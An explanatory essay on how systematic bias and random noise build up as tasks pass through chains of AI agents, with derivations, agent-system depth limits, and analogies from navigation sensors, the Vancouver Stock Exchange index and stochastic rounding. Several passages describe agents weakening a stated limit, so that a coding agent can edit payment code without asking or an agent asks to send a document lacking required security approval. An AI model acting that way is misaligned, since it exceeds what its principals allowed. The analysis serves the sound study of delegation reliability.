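# Systematic bias and random noise in long chains of AI delegation

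## What a delegation chain passes on, and what counts as bias or noise

A delegation chain is a sequence of AI agents in which each agent receives a task from the one before it and passes a version of that task to the next. The agents are language models, which read and write text, and they have tools for searching files, editing code or sending messages. A long job can involve more text than a model can take into account at once, so a manager model gives parts of the job to subagents and reads only their reports. Agents reword the task at every handoff, which can slightly change its meaning. Some of these changes go in the same direction almost every time an agent restates a task, which statisticians call bias. Others vary in direction from one run to the next, which they call noise.

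Take an online shop. Its owner tells an AI manager that checkout has been slow since last week and that the new discount module is probably the cause. The manager should find the problem and fix it, but ask before changing any payment code, and the site has to hold up during Friday's sale. The manager briefs a debugging agent, which looks around and then briefs a coding agent to make the repair. In an invented but unremarkable version of this exchange, the messages carry the following:

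| | Owner to manager | Manager to debugging agent | Debugging agent to coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make checkout fast again | Find and fix what slows checkout | Make the discount module faster |
| Limit | Ask before changing payment code | Avoid changing payment code | Keep payment changes small |
| Certainty about the cause | "Probably" the discount module | "Most likely" the discount module | It "is" the discount module |
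| Implied purpose | A stable site for Friday's sale | Needed by Friday | (absent) |

Each message here is acceptable on its own. "Avoid changing" is a tolerable paraphrase of "ask before changing", and an agent that has just read the discount module's code might well drop "most likely" to keep its brief short. But the coding agent can now edit payment code without asking. It has no reason to look for another cause, and it doesn't know that a bold rewrite just before a sale is a bad idea, even if the result is fast.

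The subagent also cannot look up what the owner wrote. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, a page in Anthropic's manual for developers using its Claude models, a parent agent passes an ordinary subagent only the prompt. The subagent also has its own standing instructions, its tools and usually the project's instruction file, but not the parent's conversation. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of that conversation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* adds that Claude itself writes the prompt as a summary of the task. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal AI agents, identifies a weakness in relying on the manager's prose for a correct specification, because software could check a "typed contract", a form with fixed fields, for missing information.

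Advice on writing such a prompt covers some rows of the table better than others. Anthropic's engineers, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, ask for an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Their list omits the sender's degree of certainty and the purpose behind the objective. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) goes further and includes authority, accountability and "clarity of intent" in what a delegator has to hand over.

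Omission is the easiest failure to count. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI applications, a managing agent delegates work such as coding to subagents that see only what it writes to them. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the manager knew the name of a required data field but never passed it on, a loss over a single handoff. The true rate is probably higher, because if the manager mentioned a detail only after a subagent had written the code, the error counted as the subagent's. The recorded omissions clustered in the compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds averaged a score of 0.18, against 0.44 for the others.

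### Layers, depth and a scale with a direction

A layer is one handoff, in which an agent interprets the task it received and either restates it or carries it out. Depth, written *n*, is the number of layers between the original instruction and the point where somebody judges the result. If the shop owner judges the repaired site, the depth is three, because the manager, the debugging agent and the coding agent each interpreted the task once. If the owner instead judges only the brief given to the coding agent, the depth is two.

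Deviation is how far the current version of the task is from the original, on a stated scale. Certainty, for example, can be measured by having a fixed panel of readers put a percentage on each wording. Suppose the panel reads the owner's "probably" as 70%, the manager's "most likely" as 80% and the debugging agent's "is" as 98%. The manager's brief then deviates from the owner's message by +10 points, and the debugging agent's by +28, including 18 from its own layer. If the debugging agent had written "possibly", which the panel might read as 40%, the deviation would have been −30. Because the scale is signed, a shift up and a later shift down can cancel.

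*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that each handoff preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, so the share lost after *k* handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε set at 0.03 for illustration, five handoffs lose 14.1% of the intent and ten lose 26.3%. Loss can only grow in this formula, which suits a data field that drops out of a brief and that no later agent can recover. The formula does not suit changes in certainty, because an agent that softens an overstated claim brings the task back towards what the principal meant.

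Deviations on a signed scale should cancel only when one repairs the other. If the scale counts the details in a brief, an agent that drops one requirement and invents another scores zero, although the brief is now wrong in two ways. The scale also has to measure the property that matters. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reviewing agent that finds a document lacks the security approval it needs before anyone sends it outside the company. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway. A scale that records only whether the brief mentions approval would show no deviation, while a scale for the force of the limit, running from "ignore this" to "never, under any circumstances", would show a large negative one. Sun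 and colleagues sort handoffs into those that preserve a limit and those that weaken or lose it. They have no category for a limit that becomes stricter, so their scores can't reveal that error.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists four respects in which a delegated agent can depart from its mandate: the goal it pursues, the authority it exercises, the constraints it respects and the way it carries out the task over time. Force and certainty can each be placed on a single scale fairly easily. But when a goal drifts from "fast checkout" to "fast discount module", it changes in kind, so no single number can fully describe the change.

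### What repeated runs reveal

An observer needs repeated runs of the same handoff to tell whether a brief's deviation is bias or noise. The table below shows invented deviations, in percentage points, for two models that each restate the owner's 70% claim five times.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Variance | Mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +9 | +11 | +10 | +12 | +8 | +10 | 2 | 102 |
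| Model B | +14 | −9 | 0 | −13 | +8 | 0 | 102 | 102 |

Model A overstates the claim by nearly the same amount in every run. Model B is off by as much as 14 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaging over runs shows bias because random shifts up and down offset each other, leaving the shift that all runs share. The spread around that average shows noise, because a shared shift doesn't change it.

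Bias, written μ, is the average signed deviation added per layer, taken over many tasks and runs. The average covers many tasks because a model might inflate "probably" and deflate "rarely". Noise, written σ, is the standard deviation of the part of each layer's deviation that is drawn afresh at each layer and averages to zero. The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average, and its square is the variance. If an odd phrase in one task leads every agent down the chain to the same misreading, that misreading is not noise, because it is not drawn afresh at each layer, even if it would average out over a thousand other tasks. This definition follows measurement science, where JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably in replicate measurements and notes that people generally assume its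 expectation to be zero.

The mean-square error combines the two. Write one layer's deviation as *d* = μ + *e*, where *e* is the random part. Squaring gives μ² + 2μ*e* + *e*². Over many runs *e* averages to zero, so the middle term vanishes, and the average of *e*² is the variance σ². Hence

mean-square error = μ² + σ²

For Model A that is 10² + 2 = 102, and for Model B it is 0² + 102 = 102. By this measure, the two models are equally inaccurate at a single layer, typically missing by about ten points. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the same equation in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, calling it "completely trivial" and extremely important, because it puts scatter on the same footing as bias. He was mostly interested in differences between people, such as insurance underwriters who price the same case differently. Noise in a delegation chain also includes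 differences between one model's attempts at the same task.

Five runs are too few for a real test. With a scatter as wide as Model B's, the average of five runs is uncertain by four or five points, so an unbiased model could easily look biased. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of language models into bias and variance in this way in *The Hot Mess of AI*, and generally took at least 30 samples per question. They kept the model fixed and varied only the random seed and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt.

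Noise is easier to measure than bias, because the spread of a set of answers can be computed without knowing the right one. Kahneman recommends a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to interchangeable employees and compares their judgments. Executives at one insurer expected their underwriters to differ by around 10%, but the audit found a difference of about 55%. Measuring bias also requires a target to compare the answers with. Hägele and colleagues could report the variance of answers to open-ended questions about AI safety, but not the bias, because no answer to those questions counts as correct. In a delegation chain, the original instruction survives and can serve as the target. This works well for a limit or probability that the instruction states, but not for a purpose that the owner only implied.

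### Agreement between runs

Someone who runs the shop owner's request through Model B five times gets five noticeably different briefs and has a reason to look closer. Model A's five briefs match, so the shift can be found only by comparing them with the owner's own message. Once found, though, a bias is easier to correct than noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias to a team at a shooting range whose shots all land in the same wrong place, so that an onlooker can predict where the next one will go. A reader who knows that Model A's next brief will overstate by about ten points can discount it, but has no such rule for a single brief from Model B.

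Evidence from question answering and agent tasks confirms that trusting agreement is risky, although none of it comes from delegation chains. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports repeated runs of agents on the same tasks. Agents were right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model, when they followed at most two different sequences of actions on a task, and 41–65% of the time when they followed four or more. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the pattern reversed on hard tasks. Among 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, the grader marked 52 wrong. Roughly 30% of those 52 were right answers in unexpected wording, which leaves about 36 in which the agent kept arriving at a wrong answer.

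Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Reasoning before answering appears to increase such agreement. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, changing nothing else. For the larger model, on the same science questions, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers coincided from 0.61 to 0.74. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three incorrect options, they would coincide a third of the time. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often.

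Comparing different models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Both papers used exam questions with fixed answers. Their results show that models repeat and share mistakes, which makes it plausible that models also share habits in restating a task, but those habits would have to be measured separately.

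### The depths in use

Accumulated bias grows in proportion to the number of layers, while accumulated noise grows with the square root of that number, so two models that tie at one layer, like Model A and Model B, may not tie at ten. Default settings keep most chains well short of ten layers. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a manual page for the coding agent Codex, gives a default nesting depth of 1, so the main agent can start subagents but they cannot start their own. The page advises against raising the limit without a specific need, citing the "cost and predictability risks of deeper recursion". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation unless the user changes the setting. OpenClaw, another agent system, also has a configurable limit and does not give agents at that limit the tools to start others.

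These products count depth from the main agent. The main agent's reading of the user's instruction is also a layer, so the default limits are *n* = 2 for Codex and *n* = 4 for Claude Code. The practical question is whether bias or noise is larger at depths like these, and how many more layers would change the answer.

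## How the two kinds of error add up with depth

At a single layer, Model A and Model B both miss by about ten points. In a chain of three layers, as in the shop owner's repair, Model A's shifts all point the same way, so the last message is about 30 points too sure. Model B's shifts partly offset each other, so its typical miss is only about 17 points. After ten layers the figures would be 100 and 32 points, but Model A's error can't grow that large here because three shifts of +10 already raise the owner's 70% to 100%.

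### Why variances add and standard deviations do not

Suppose every layer adds the same bias μ and a fresh random part *e* with standard deviation σ. The deviation after *n* layers is the sum of what the layers added:

total deviation = *n*μ + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ)

Each random part averages to zero over many chains, so the mean deviation after *n* layers is *n*μ. A model that adds 3 points per layer is off by an average of 30 points after ten layers.

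To find the spread around that mean, start with two layers and square the random part of the sum:

(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *e*₁² + *e*₂² + 2*e*₁*e*₂

On average, each of the two squares equals the variance σ². The product *e*₁*e*₂ is positive when both layers err in the same direction and negative when they err in opposite directions. If the second layer's error has nothing to do with the first's, these cases balance and the product averages to zero, so the total error has a variance of 2σ². With *n* layers there are *n* squares and a product for every pair of layers, and all the products average to zero. The variance is therefore *n*σ², and the standard deviation, its square root, is σ√*n*.

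Suppose two layers each independently shift the task up or down by 10 points with equal probability. The four equally likely totals are +20, 0, 0 and −20. Their squares average 200, the sum of the two variances (100 + 100), so the standard deviation is √200, or about 14 points. Adding the two standard deviations would give 20, which is too large because the second shift cancels the first in half of all cases. The standard deviations would add only if the second layer always repeated the first layer's error, making +20 and −20 the only possible totals.

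This derivation assumes that the random part of the error has an average of zero and a finite variance, and that one layer's random error is unrelated to any other's. The random part doesn't have to follow a bell curve.

Engineers use the same result to predict how fast the error in a navigation system's direction grows. A gyroscope measures how fast a vehicle is turning, and a computer adds up the readings to work out which way the vehicle points. Woodman (2007) shows in *An introduction to inertial navigation* that a constant error in the readings produces an angular error that grows in proportion to time, while random error produces a spread that grows with the square root of time. For one commercial gyroscope, the random part of the angular error has a standard deviation of 0.2° after one hour and 0.28° after two. A constant reading error that put the angle off by 0.2° after one hour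 would put it off by 0.4° after two.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, apply a model of this type to a chain of language models. Twelve agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, take turns updating a record that contains a number, a letter and a level. Each agent sees only the rules and the current record, so errors can pass between agents only through the record. Parks and Alharthi give each agent a random error with an average of zero, and derive that the error after *t* agents grows no faster than √*t*. They explain the result by saying that each agent passes on a "small non-zero bias", but their equation has no bias term. Adding one would make the error grow in proportion to *t*.

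Their measurements can't show which description is right. They report the sum of the absolute errors over all twelve steps, which averaged about 2,094 over 100 trials. This sum rises at every step that has any error, whether from bias or noise. It grows roughly as the square of the number of steps under bias and as the 1.5th power under noise, but either law can fit a single total at twelve steps with a suitable constant. The signed error at each depth would distinguish the two.

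### The crossover depth

The mean-square error of a single layer is the squared bias plus the variance. The same identity holds for a whole chain, with *n*μ in place of μ and *n*σ² in place of σ²:

mean-square error after *n* layers = *n*²μ² + *n*σ²

At small depths the noise term can be much the larger, but the bias term grows faster and, unless μ is exactly zero, eventually overtakes it. The two are equal when *n*²μ² = *n*σ². Dividing both sides by *n*μ² gives the crossover depth:

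*n*\* = σ²/μ²

For Model A, with a bias of 10 and a variance of 2, this is 0.02, so bias is already the larger error at the first layer. Model B has no bias and therefore no crossover. A more interesting case is a model whose bias is a fifth of its noise, μ = 0.2σ, which puts the crossover at 25 layers:

| Layers | Bias | Noise | Typical total error | Noise's share of the mean-square error | Chains that end up on the side the bias favours |
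|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2σ | 1σ | 1.02σ | 96% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.8σ | 2σ | 2.15σ | 86% | 66% |
| 25 | 5σ | 5σ | 7.07σ | 50% | 84% |
| 100 | 20σ | 10σ | 22.4σ | 20% | 98% |

The typical total error is the square root of the mean-square error. The last column assumes a bell curve. At four layers, a third of the chains still err in the opposite direction from the bias, so someone who inspected a handful of finished tasks might well see no pattern. At 100 layers, almost every chain errs in the direction of the bias.

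Hägele and colleagues call noise's share of the error "error-incoherence". In this model it equals *n*\*/(*n*\* + *n*), which falls as the chain gets longer. They compare failures that come mostly from variance to industrial accidents, and describe failures that come mostly from bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. By that description, agents with the same habits would produce accidents in a chain of four and something closer to pursuit of a wrong objective in a chain of 100, although no agent has adopted a new goal.

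A chain can become unreliable well before it reaches the crossover depth. Suppose a brief stops being usable once it is 3σ from the original. With μ = 0.2σ, the typical total error reaches 3σ at about seven layers, with bias contributing 1.4σ and noise 2.6σ. This chain fails mainly through noise, long before the crossover at layer 25. A designer can use the crossover to decide which error to work on at a given depth, but whether the total error is tolerable depends on the task.

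### How large a bias matters in a short chain

Turning the formula round gives the bias that matches the noise at a chosen depth, μ = σ/√*n*:

| Depth at which bias equals noise | Required bias |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71σ |
| 4 | 0.50σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ |
| 25 | 0.20σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ |

Under the default settings, a chain can have at most two layers in OpenAI's Codex and four in Claude Code. For the total bias to equal the total noise within these limits, a model's bias at each layer would have to be 71% of its noise in Codex and half of its noise in Claude Code. With μ = 0.2σ, noise is the larger error in both products, so a developer would benefit from reducing it first.

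The claim that bias dominates in deep chains is therefore incomplete without the ratio of μ to σ. If μ = σ, the accumulated bias already exceeds the noise at two layers, whereas if μ = 0.01σ, the noise is still larger at a thousand. Because the crossover depth depends on the square of the ratio, a modest error in estimating the ratio can change the depth greatly. If μ is known only to lie between 0.1σ and 0.3σ, the crossover could be anywhere from 11 to 100 layers.

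The time bias takes to overtake random noise can differ greatly between two gyroscopes. Woodman lists the specifications of two Honeywell models, a precise laser gyroscope and a small, cheap one on a silicon chip. The laser model's random error is 0.0035° after one hour, and its bias may wander by about 0.0035° per hour. If a bias of that size stayed constant and uncorrected, it would equal the noise after one hour. The chip's random error is 0.2° after one hour, and its bias may wander by up to 70° per hour. At that upper limit, bias would overtake noise in about three hundredths of a second. No single crossover time applies to all gyroscopes, and there is no reason to expect one for language models.

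*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the step where the error began and finds a median of five recorded hops, with a range of two to eight, between that step and the first visible symptom. Typically, an agent records a false belief about the task and sends it to another agent, which acts on it. Some of these hops take place inside one agent, so five hops are fewer than five handoffs. Even if all five were handoffs, the bias at each one would have to be 45% of the noise for total bias to match total noise.

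These failures also differ from the kind in the model. A false belief that agents pass along unchanged adds to the deviation only once. In the shop example, the debugging agent's change from "most likely" to "is" added 18 points at one layer, and a coding agent that passed on "is" would add nothing further. For a deviation to grow in proportion to depth, each layer has to add to it.

### Offsets that average to zero across tasks

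Two companies use the same model in their delegation chains. One company tells every agent, in a shared instruction file, to keep messages short. The agents drop qualifying words to save space, so each handoff makes claims 5 points more certain. The other company uses its file to tell agents to mention every risk, and each handoff makes claims 5 points less certain. A researcher who tests the model on many tasks from each company would correctly report that the average shift is zero (μ = 0).

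After four layers, the first company's claims are 20 points too certain and the second's are 20 points too doubtful. The average error across the two companies is still zero, but this helps neither of them, because shifts in one company's chains don't cancel shifts in the other's. If the 5-point shifts had been independent random noise at each layer, the typical deviation after four layers would have been 10 points.

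To include such cases, the model needs a third term, a persistent offset *b* that varies between chains but takes the same value at every layer of one chain:

deviation added by one layer = μ + *b* + *e*

Over many chains *b* averages to zero, and its standard deviation is τ. It can depend on the task, the standing instructions or anything else that stays the same along one chain but differs in the next. After *n* layers the total is *n*(μ + *b*) plus the sum of the random parts. Squaring μ + *b* gives μ² + 2μ*b* + *b*². The middle term averages to zero and *b*² averages to τ², which leaves μ² + τ². Provided the offset is unrelated to the noise, the full result is

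mean-square error after *n* layers = *n*²(μ² + τ²) + *n*σ²

Error from the persistent offset can grow in proportion to depth, as error from bias does, even when the model is unbiased on average. With the offset included, the consistent part of the error equals the noise at a depth of σ²/(μ² + τ²), which is lower than σ²/μ² whenever τ is above zero.

In an example from JCGM's guide to measurement uncertainty, a technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose own value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in a row. If the standard is slightly too high, all ten resistors are too, so the errors add in full and the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give 0.1 × √10, or 0.32 ohms, which JCGM (2008) rejects as incorrect. Nobody knows in which direction the standard is off, and the error might well average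 to zero over many standards, but it is in the same direction for all ten resistors in this row.

According to *IMU Errors and Their Effects* (2014), a technical note on navigation sensors, a motion sensor starts with a different bias each time it powers on. The navigation system can estimate that bias during the run by comparing its results with satellite positions, and then subtract it. An agent deep in a delegation chain has no such outside reference unless somebody gives it the original instruction.

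Tests of a single handoff can't reveal how much of the scatter is persistent. With one attempt per task, the persistent offset and the fresh noise both appear as spread, and the researcher sees only their combined variance, τ² + σ². Suppose that variance is 100, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 points, and that there is no overall bias. The same single-layer result is compatible with very different errors at nine layers:

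| Share of the variance that persists | Typical error after 1 layer | Typical error after 9 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 |
| 10% | 10 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | 67 |
| All | 10 | 90 |

Even if a persistent offset accounts for only 10% of the error variance at each handoff, which a researcher could easily overlook, it contributes as much variance as all the fresh noise by the ninth layer. Repeating one handoff several times on the same task would separate an offset tied to the task from fresh noise. If the offset changes from run to run, researchers can detect it only by following a chain over several layers.

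The equations that Parks and Alharthi propose have no persistent offset either. An extension lets agents working side by side on the same step share part of their error, as agents built on the same model may. But Parks and Alharthi draw the shared part anew at each step, again with an average of zero, so along the chain it still grows only with the square root of depth. To represent a habit shared by all twelve agents, the equations would need a term that stayed the same from step to step.

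### Deviations in several properties at once

A brief has many properties, such as its degree of certainty, level of detail, scope and deadline, and a single handoff can shift several of them. If we measure each property on its own signed scale, the brief's deviation from the original is a vector with one component per property. Noise moves this vector in a random direction at each handoff, while a bias keeps pushing it in the same direction.

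Suppose each of ten properties is scaled so that its noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit per layer, and only certainty is biased, by 0.5 units per layer. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the arrow is the sum of the squared deviations in the ten properties. After *n* layers, noise has added 10*n* to this sum on average and bias has added 0.25*n*², so the two are equal at layer 40. For certainty alone, noise adds an average of only 1 per layer, and the two are equal at layer 4.

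At 20 layers, a researcher who measured only the overall distance between the first and last brief would attribute two thirds of the squared distance to noise. A researcher who measured certainty separately would find that bias had shifted it by 10 units, with a random spread of 4.5. An overall measure can therefore hide a bias in the one property that determines whether the result is safe to use. Such measures are common. *Spectral Dynamics of Semantic Drift in Clinical Multi-Agent Language Model Networks* (2026), a mathematical model of medical agents that exchange messages, reduces each agent's state to its similarity to a reference text. Two messages that depart from the reference in opposite directions can have the same similarity score, so the score doesn't show the direction of drift. The model also treats drift as noise of equal strength in every direction, though the paper concedes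 that the errors of real language models drift in particular directions.

*Spectral Principal Paths* (2025) shows how much direction matters with a calculation about the layers inside a neural network. These layers are unrelated to handoffs between agents, but the geometry is the same. Suppose each of 32 layers turns an internal signal by about 5.7°. If all the turns go the same way, the total is about 182°, and the signal ends up pointing backwards. If the directions are independent, the expected total is about 32°. The paper treats the larger figure as a worst case and reports that the smaller one fits the stability found in practice.

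*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistic that could help to distinguish bias from noise in a delegation chain. It takes the straight-line distance between a model's internal states at the start and end of its reasoning, and divides it by the number of steps. With pure noise, the result shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, because the distance grows only with the square root of that number. With a constant bias, the result settles at the size of the bias. In the paper's data, correct reasoning tends to cover more distance per step, with fewer sharp turns, than incorrect reasoning. Steady movement in one direction is therefore a good sign when a model is solving a problem, but it would be a fault in a delegation chain, where each agent is supposed to pass on the task without changing its meaning.

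### What the derivation assumes

The two growth laws rest on five assumptions, each of which enters at an identifiable point.

| Assumption | What it means for a handoff | Where the derivation uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive shifts | An agent shifts the task by the same amount, on average, however far it has already moved | The total is a plain sum over layers |
| Independent noise | A random shift at one layer says nothing about the next | The products of random parts average to zero |
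| Constant bias | Every layer has the same μ | The mean deviation is *n*μ |
| Signed scale | A shift down can repair an earlier shift up | Noise partly cancels |
| No correction | No agent or person compares the task with the original and restores it | Deviations stay in the sum |

The assumption of constant bias is the easiest to relax. Layers may differ because a chain mixes models or because briefing an agent differs from carrying out the work. The mean deviation is then the sum of the layers' biases and the total variance is the sum of their variances, but these sums no longer simplify to *n*μ and *n*σ². The other assumptions affect the growth laws.

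Errors are not additive in the experiment by Parks and Alharthi. Their derivation requires that an agent does not enlarge an error it inherits, but the first rule in their task multiplies the number in the record by 1.25 or 0.75, depending on the letter. An inherited error of 10 therefore becomes 12.5 or 7.5 even if the agent makes no mistake. Later rules branch at fixed thresholds, so a small error can change which branch the calculation follows. Rewording a brief involves no such arithmetic, although an agent might still exaggerate an overstated claim more than a cautious one.

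In some models of delegation, losses multiply across tiers. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates that each additional tier keeps at least a little over half of the yield. Compared with a single agent, two tiers keep 53.6%, three keep 28.7% and four keep 15.4%. The paper describes this penalty as an upper bound because two biases in the data exaggerate it. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so losing the same fraction at each tier adds a constant bias per tier. Random variation in the loss would grow with the square root of depth. Whether shifts are additive can therefore depend on the scale used to measure them.

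Independence between agents' errors matters in a different way when we count failures instead of adding up shifts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) considers an attack on a chain of *d* agents in which one agent's error is enough to make the whole chain fail. If the agents err independently, the chance of failure rises with depth by the same formula that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies to lost intent. The paper notes that models of the same family often share biases, which breaks the assumption of independence. When errors tend to occur together, more chains have no errors at all, so the chance of failure is lower than the formula predicts. In a sum of signed shifts, however, agents that tend to err in the same direction cancel fewer of each other's errors, so the total deviation spreads more widely than σ√*n*. Using one model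 throughout could therefore make a system look more reliable to a designer who counts broken chains, even though the chains that do fail end up further from what the user asked.

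## The same arithmetic in computer rounding and human message chains

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round constantly. Each small rounding error carries into the next calculation, much as the wording of a brief carries into a subagent's work. Engineers can calculate the size and direction of these errors exactly, so rounding tests the two growth laws much more cleanly than any chain of agents.

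A program that always cuts off the last digit has a bias, because it makes positive numbers slightly too small. If it rounds to the nearest digit instead, its results are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors usually behave more like noise.

### The Vancouver Stock Exchange index

In January 1982 the Vancouver Stock Exchange started a new share index at 1000.000. Twenty-two months later the index stood at 524.811, even though, as Szpiro (2006) notes in *The Secret Life of Numbers*, the average value of the stocks had risen by about 10%.

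The cause was a rounding error. Whenever a share price changed, a computer updated the index from its previous value and dropped every digit after the third decimal place. *Why Round When Truncating Is So Much Easier?*, a legal blog post, quotes an example from the Wall Street Journal in which 540.32567 became 540.325, although 540.326 is closer. In late November 1983 the exchange corrected the index to 1098.892, raising it by 574.081 points.

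The computer scientist Robert Floyd checked whether such tiny errors could explain so large a loss. In an unpublished note, *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (1985), he estimates that cutting a number from four decimal places to three loses 0.00045 on average, because the dropped digit averages 4.5. The Wall Street Journal reported 2,800 updates on an average day. With 21 trading days a month, that makes about 1.29 million updates in 22 months, so the bias per update was

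574.081 / 1,293,600 ≈ 0.00044 points

This is very close to Floyd's estimate. If the computer worked with more than four decimal places before cutting, as the newspaper's example suggests, the expected loss per update would be 0.0005. The count of updates is too rough to distinguish the two cases.

The noise was far smaller than the bias. The amount dropped varied between updates with a standard deviation of about 0.00029 points, which adds up to only about 0.33 points over 1.29 million independent updates. Rounding to the nearest digit produces the same noise without the bias, so it would probably have left the index off by about a third of a point. With truncation, bias is the larger error from the first update, and after 22 months it was more than 1,700 times the noise.

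The loss also sped up. According to the Toronto Star, which Floyd quotes, the index stood at 725 after a year when it should have been 960. That is a loss of about 20 points a month, and over the next ten months the average rose to 34 points a month. If truncation was the only cause, the exchange must have been updating the index more often, since truncation error depends on the number of updates, not the time elapsed.

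The errors accumulated only because each update started from the last truncated value. If the computer had recalculated the index from share prices every time, truncation could never have lowered it by more than 0.001 points.

### Rounding at random

Rounding to the nearest digit can also be biased. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that rounds π to 3.142 and repeatedly adds it to itself. Every addition contributes the same error of about +0.00041.

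Stochastic rounding avoids this by choosing between the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. Since π lies about 59% of the way from 3.141 to 3.142, the program rounds up with a probability of 59% and down with a probability of 41%, and the average over many roundings is exactly π. A single rounding is typically less accurate than before, because the program sometimes picks the more distant value. Over many additions the comparison reverses:

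| Number of additions | Error when rounding to nearest | Typical error with stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00041 | 0.00049 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.0049 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.049 |

Stochastic rounding therefore removes the systematic bias but adds random error. In this example, it has the smaller typical error from the second addition onwards.

Randomness alone would not remove the bias. A program that tossed a fair coin between 3.141 and 3.142 would average 3.1415, slightly below π, so its total would be about 0.93 too low after 10,000 additions. In *The Positive Effects of Stochastic Rounding in Numerical Algorithms*, El Arar, Sohier and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in a method for solving differential equations step by step. Errors accumulated under both ordinary and coin-toss rounding, but not when the probabilities were set by the distances to the two nearest values.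 A language model's wording also varies from run to run, but that doesn't make it faithful to the brief on average.

Croci, Fasi and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic rounding*, trace the idea to a 1949 proposal by the mathematician George Forsythe, who wanted to reduce rounding errors that a colleague had noticed on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

### What the error analyses prove and assume

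Numerical analysts long relied on a rule of thumb that the rounding error after *n* operations grows in practice with √*n*, even though the worst case grows with *n*. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, turned the rule into a theorem. Let *u* be the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the accumulated relative error stays below about λ√*n* · *u* with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−λ²/2), where the analyst chooses λ. With λ = 4, the probability is above 99.9%. For a million operations, the limit is about 4,000*u*, compared with a worst case of about 1,000,000*u*.

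Ordinary rounding doesn't always meet these conditions. In experiments by Connolly, Higham and Mary (*Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*), the error grew in proportion to *n* when all the numbers being added were the same, because the computer made the same rounding error over long stretches. The error also grew in proportion to *n* when the running total became so large that small additions no longer changed it. Croci and colleagues illustrate this second problem with a computer that keeps only one digit. It rounds 1 + 0.1 back to 1, however often it repeats the addition. With stochastic rounding, it has a 10% chance of rounding 1.1 up to 2, so the average result is the correct 1.1.

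Connolly and colleagues prove that the errors of stochastic rounding average to zero, whatever the data. They also show that the √*n* law doesn't require the errors to be fully independent. Each rounded result feeds into the next calculation, so an early error affects which errors are possible later. But the next error still averages to zero whatever the earlier ones were, a property called mean independence. The products of errors at different steps therefore average to zero, as the derivation of the law requires.

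The weaker condition is useful for delegation chains, where strict independence is implausible. An agent's misreading depends on the wording it receives, and a vague brief may produce more scattered readings than a precise one. This dependence doesn't by itself stop noise from cancelling.

However, stochastic rounding doubles the largest possible error in one operation. When Connolly and colleagues added products of random numbers between −1 and 1, ordinary rounding had no consistent error and was slightly more accurate than stochastic rounding. Stochastic rounding can also give results that are wrong on average. If a rounded number is equally likely to be 1 or 3, it averages 2, but its reciprocal averages 0.67 instead of 0.5. The proof that the average result is exact therefore covers sums and products of matrices, but not procedures that divide by already rounded results, where noise at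 one step can create a bias at the next.

Real computer chips fall slightly short of the theory because they use a limited number of random bits to choose the rounding direction. El arar, Fasi and colleagues (2024) show in *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* that this leaves a bias whose size depends on the number of bits. In a later survey, they recommend that sums of *n* terms use a number of random bits equal to roughly half the base-2 logarithm of *n*, or about ten bits for a million terms.

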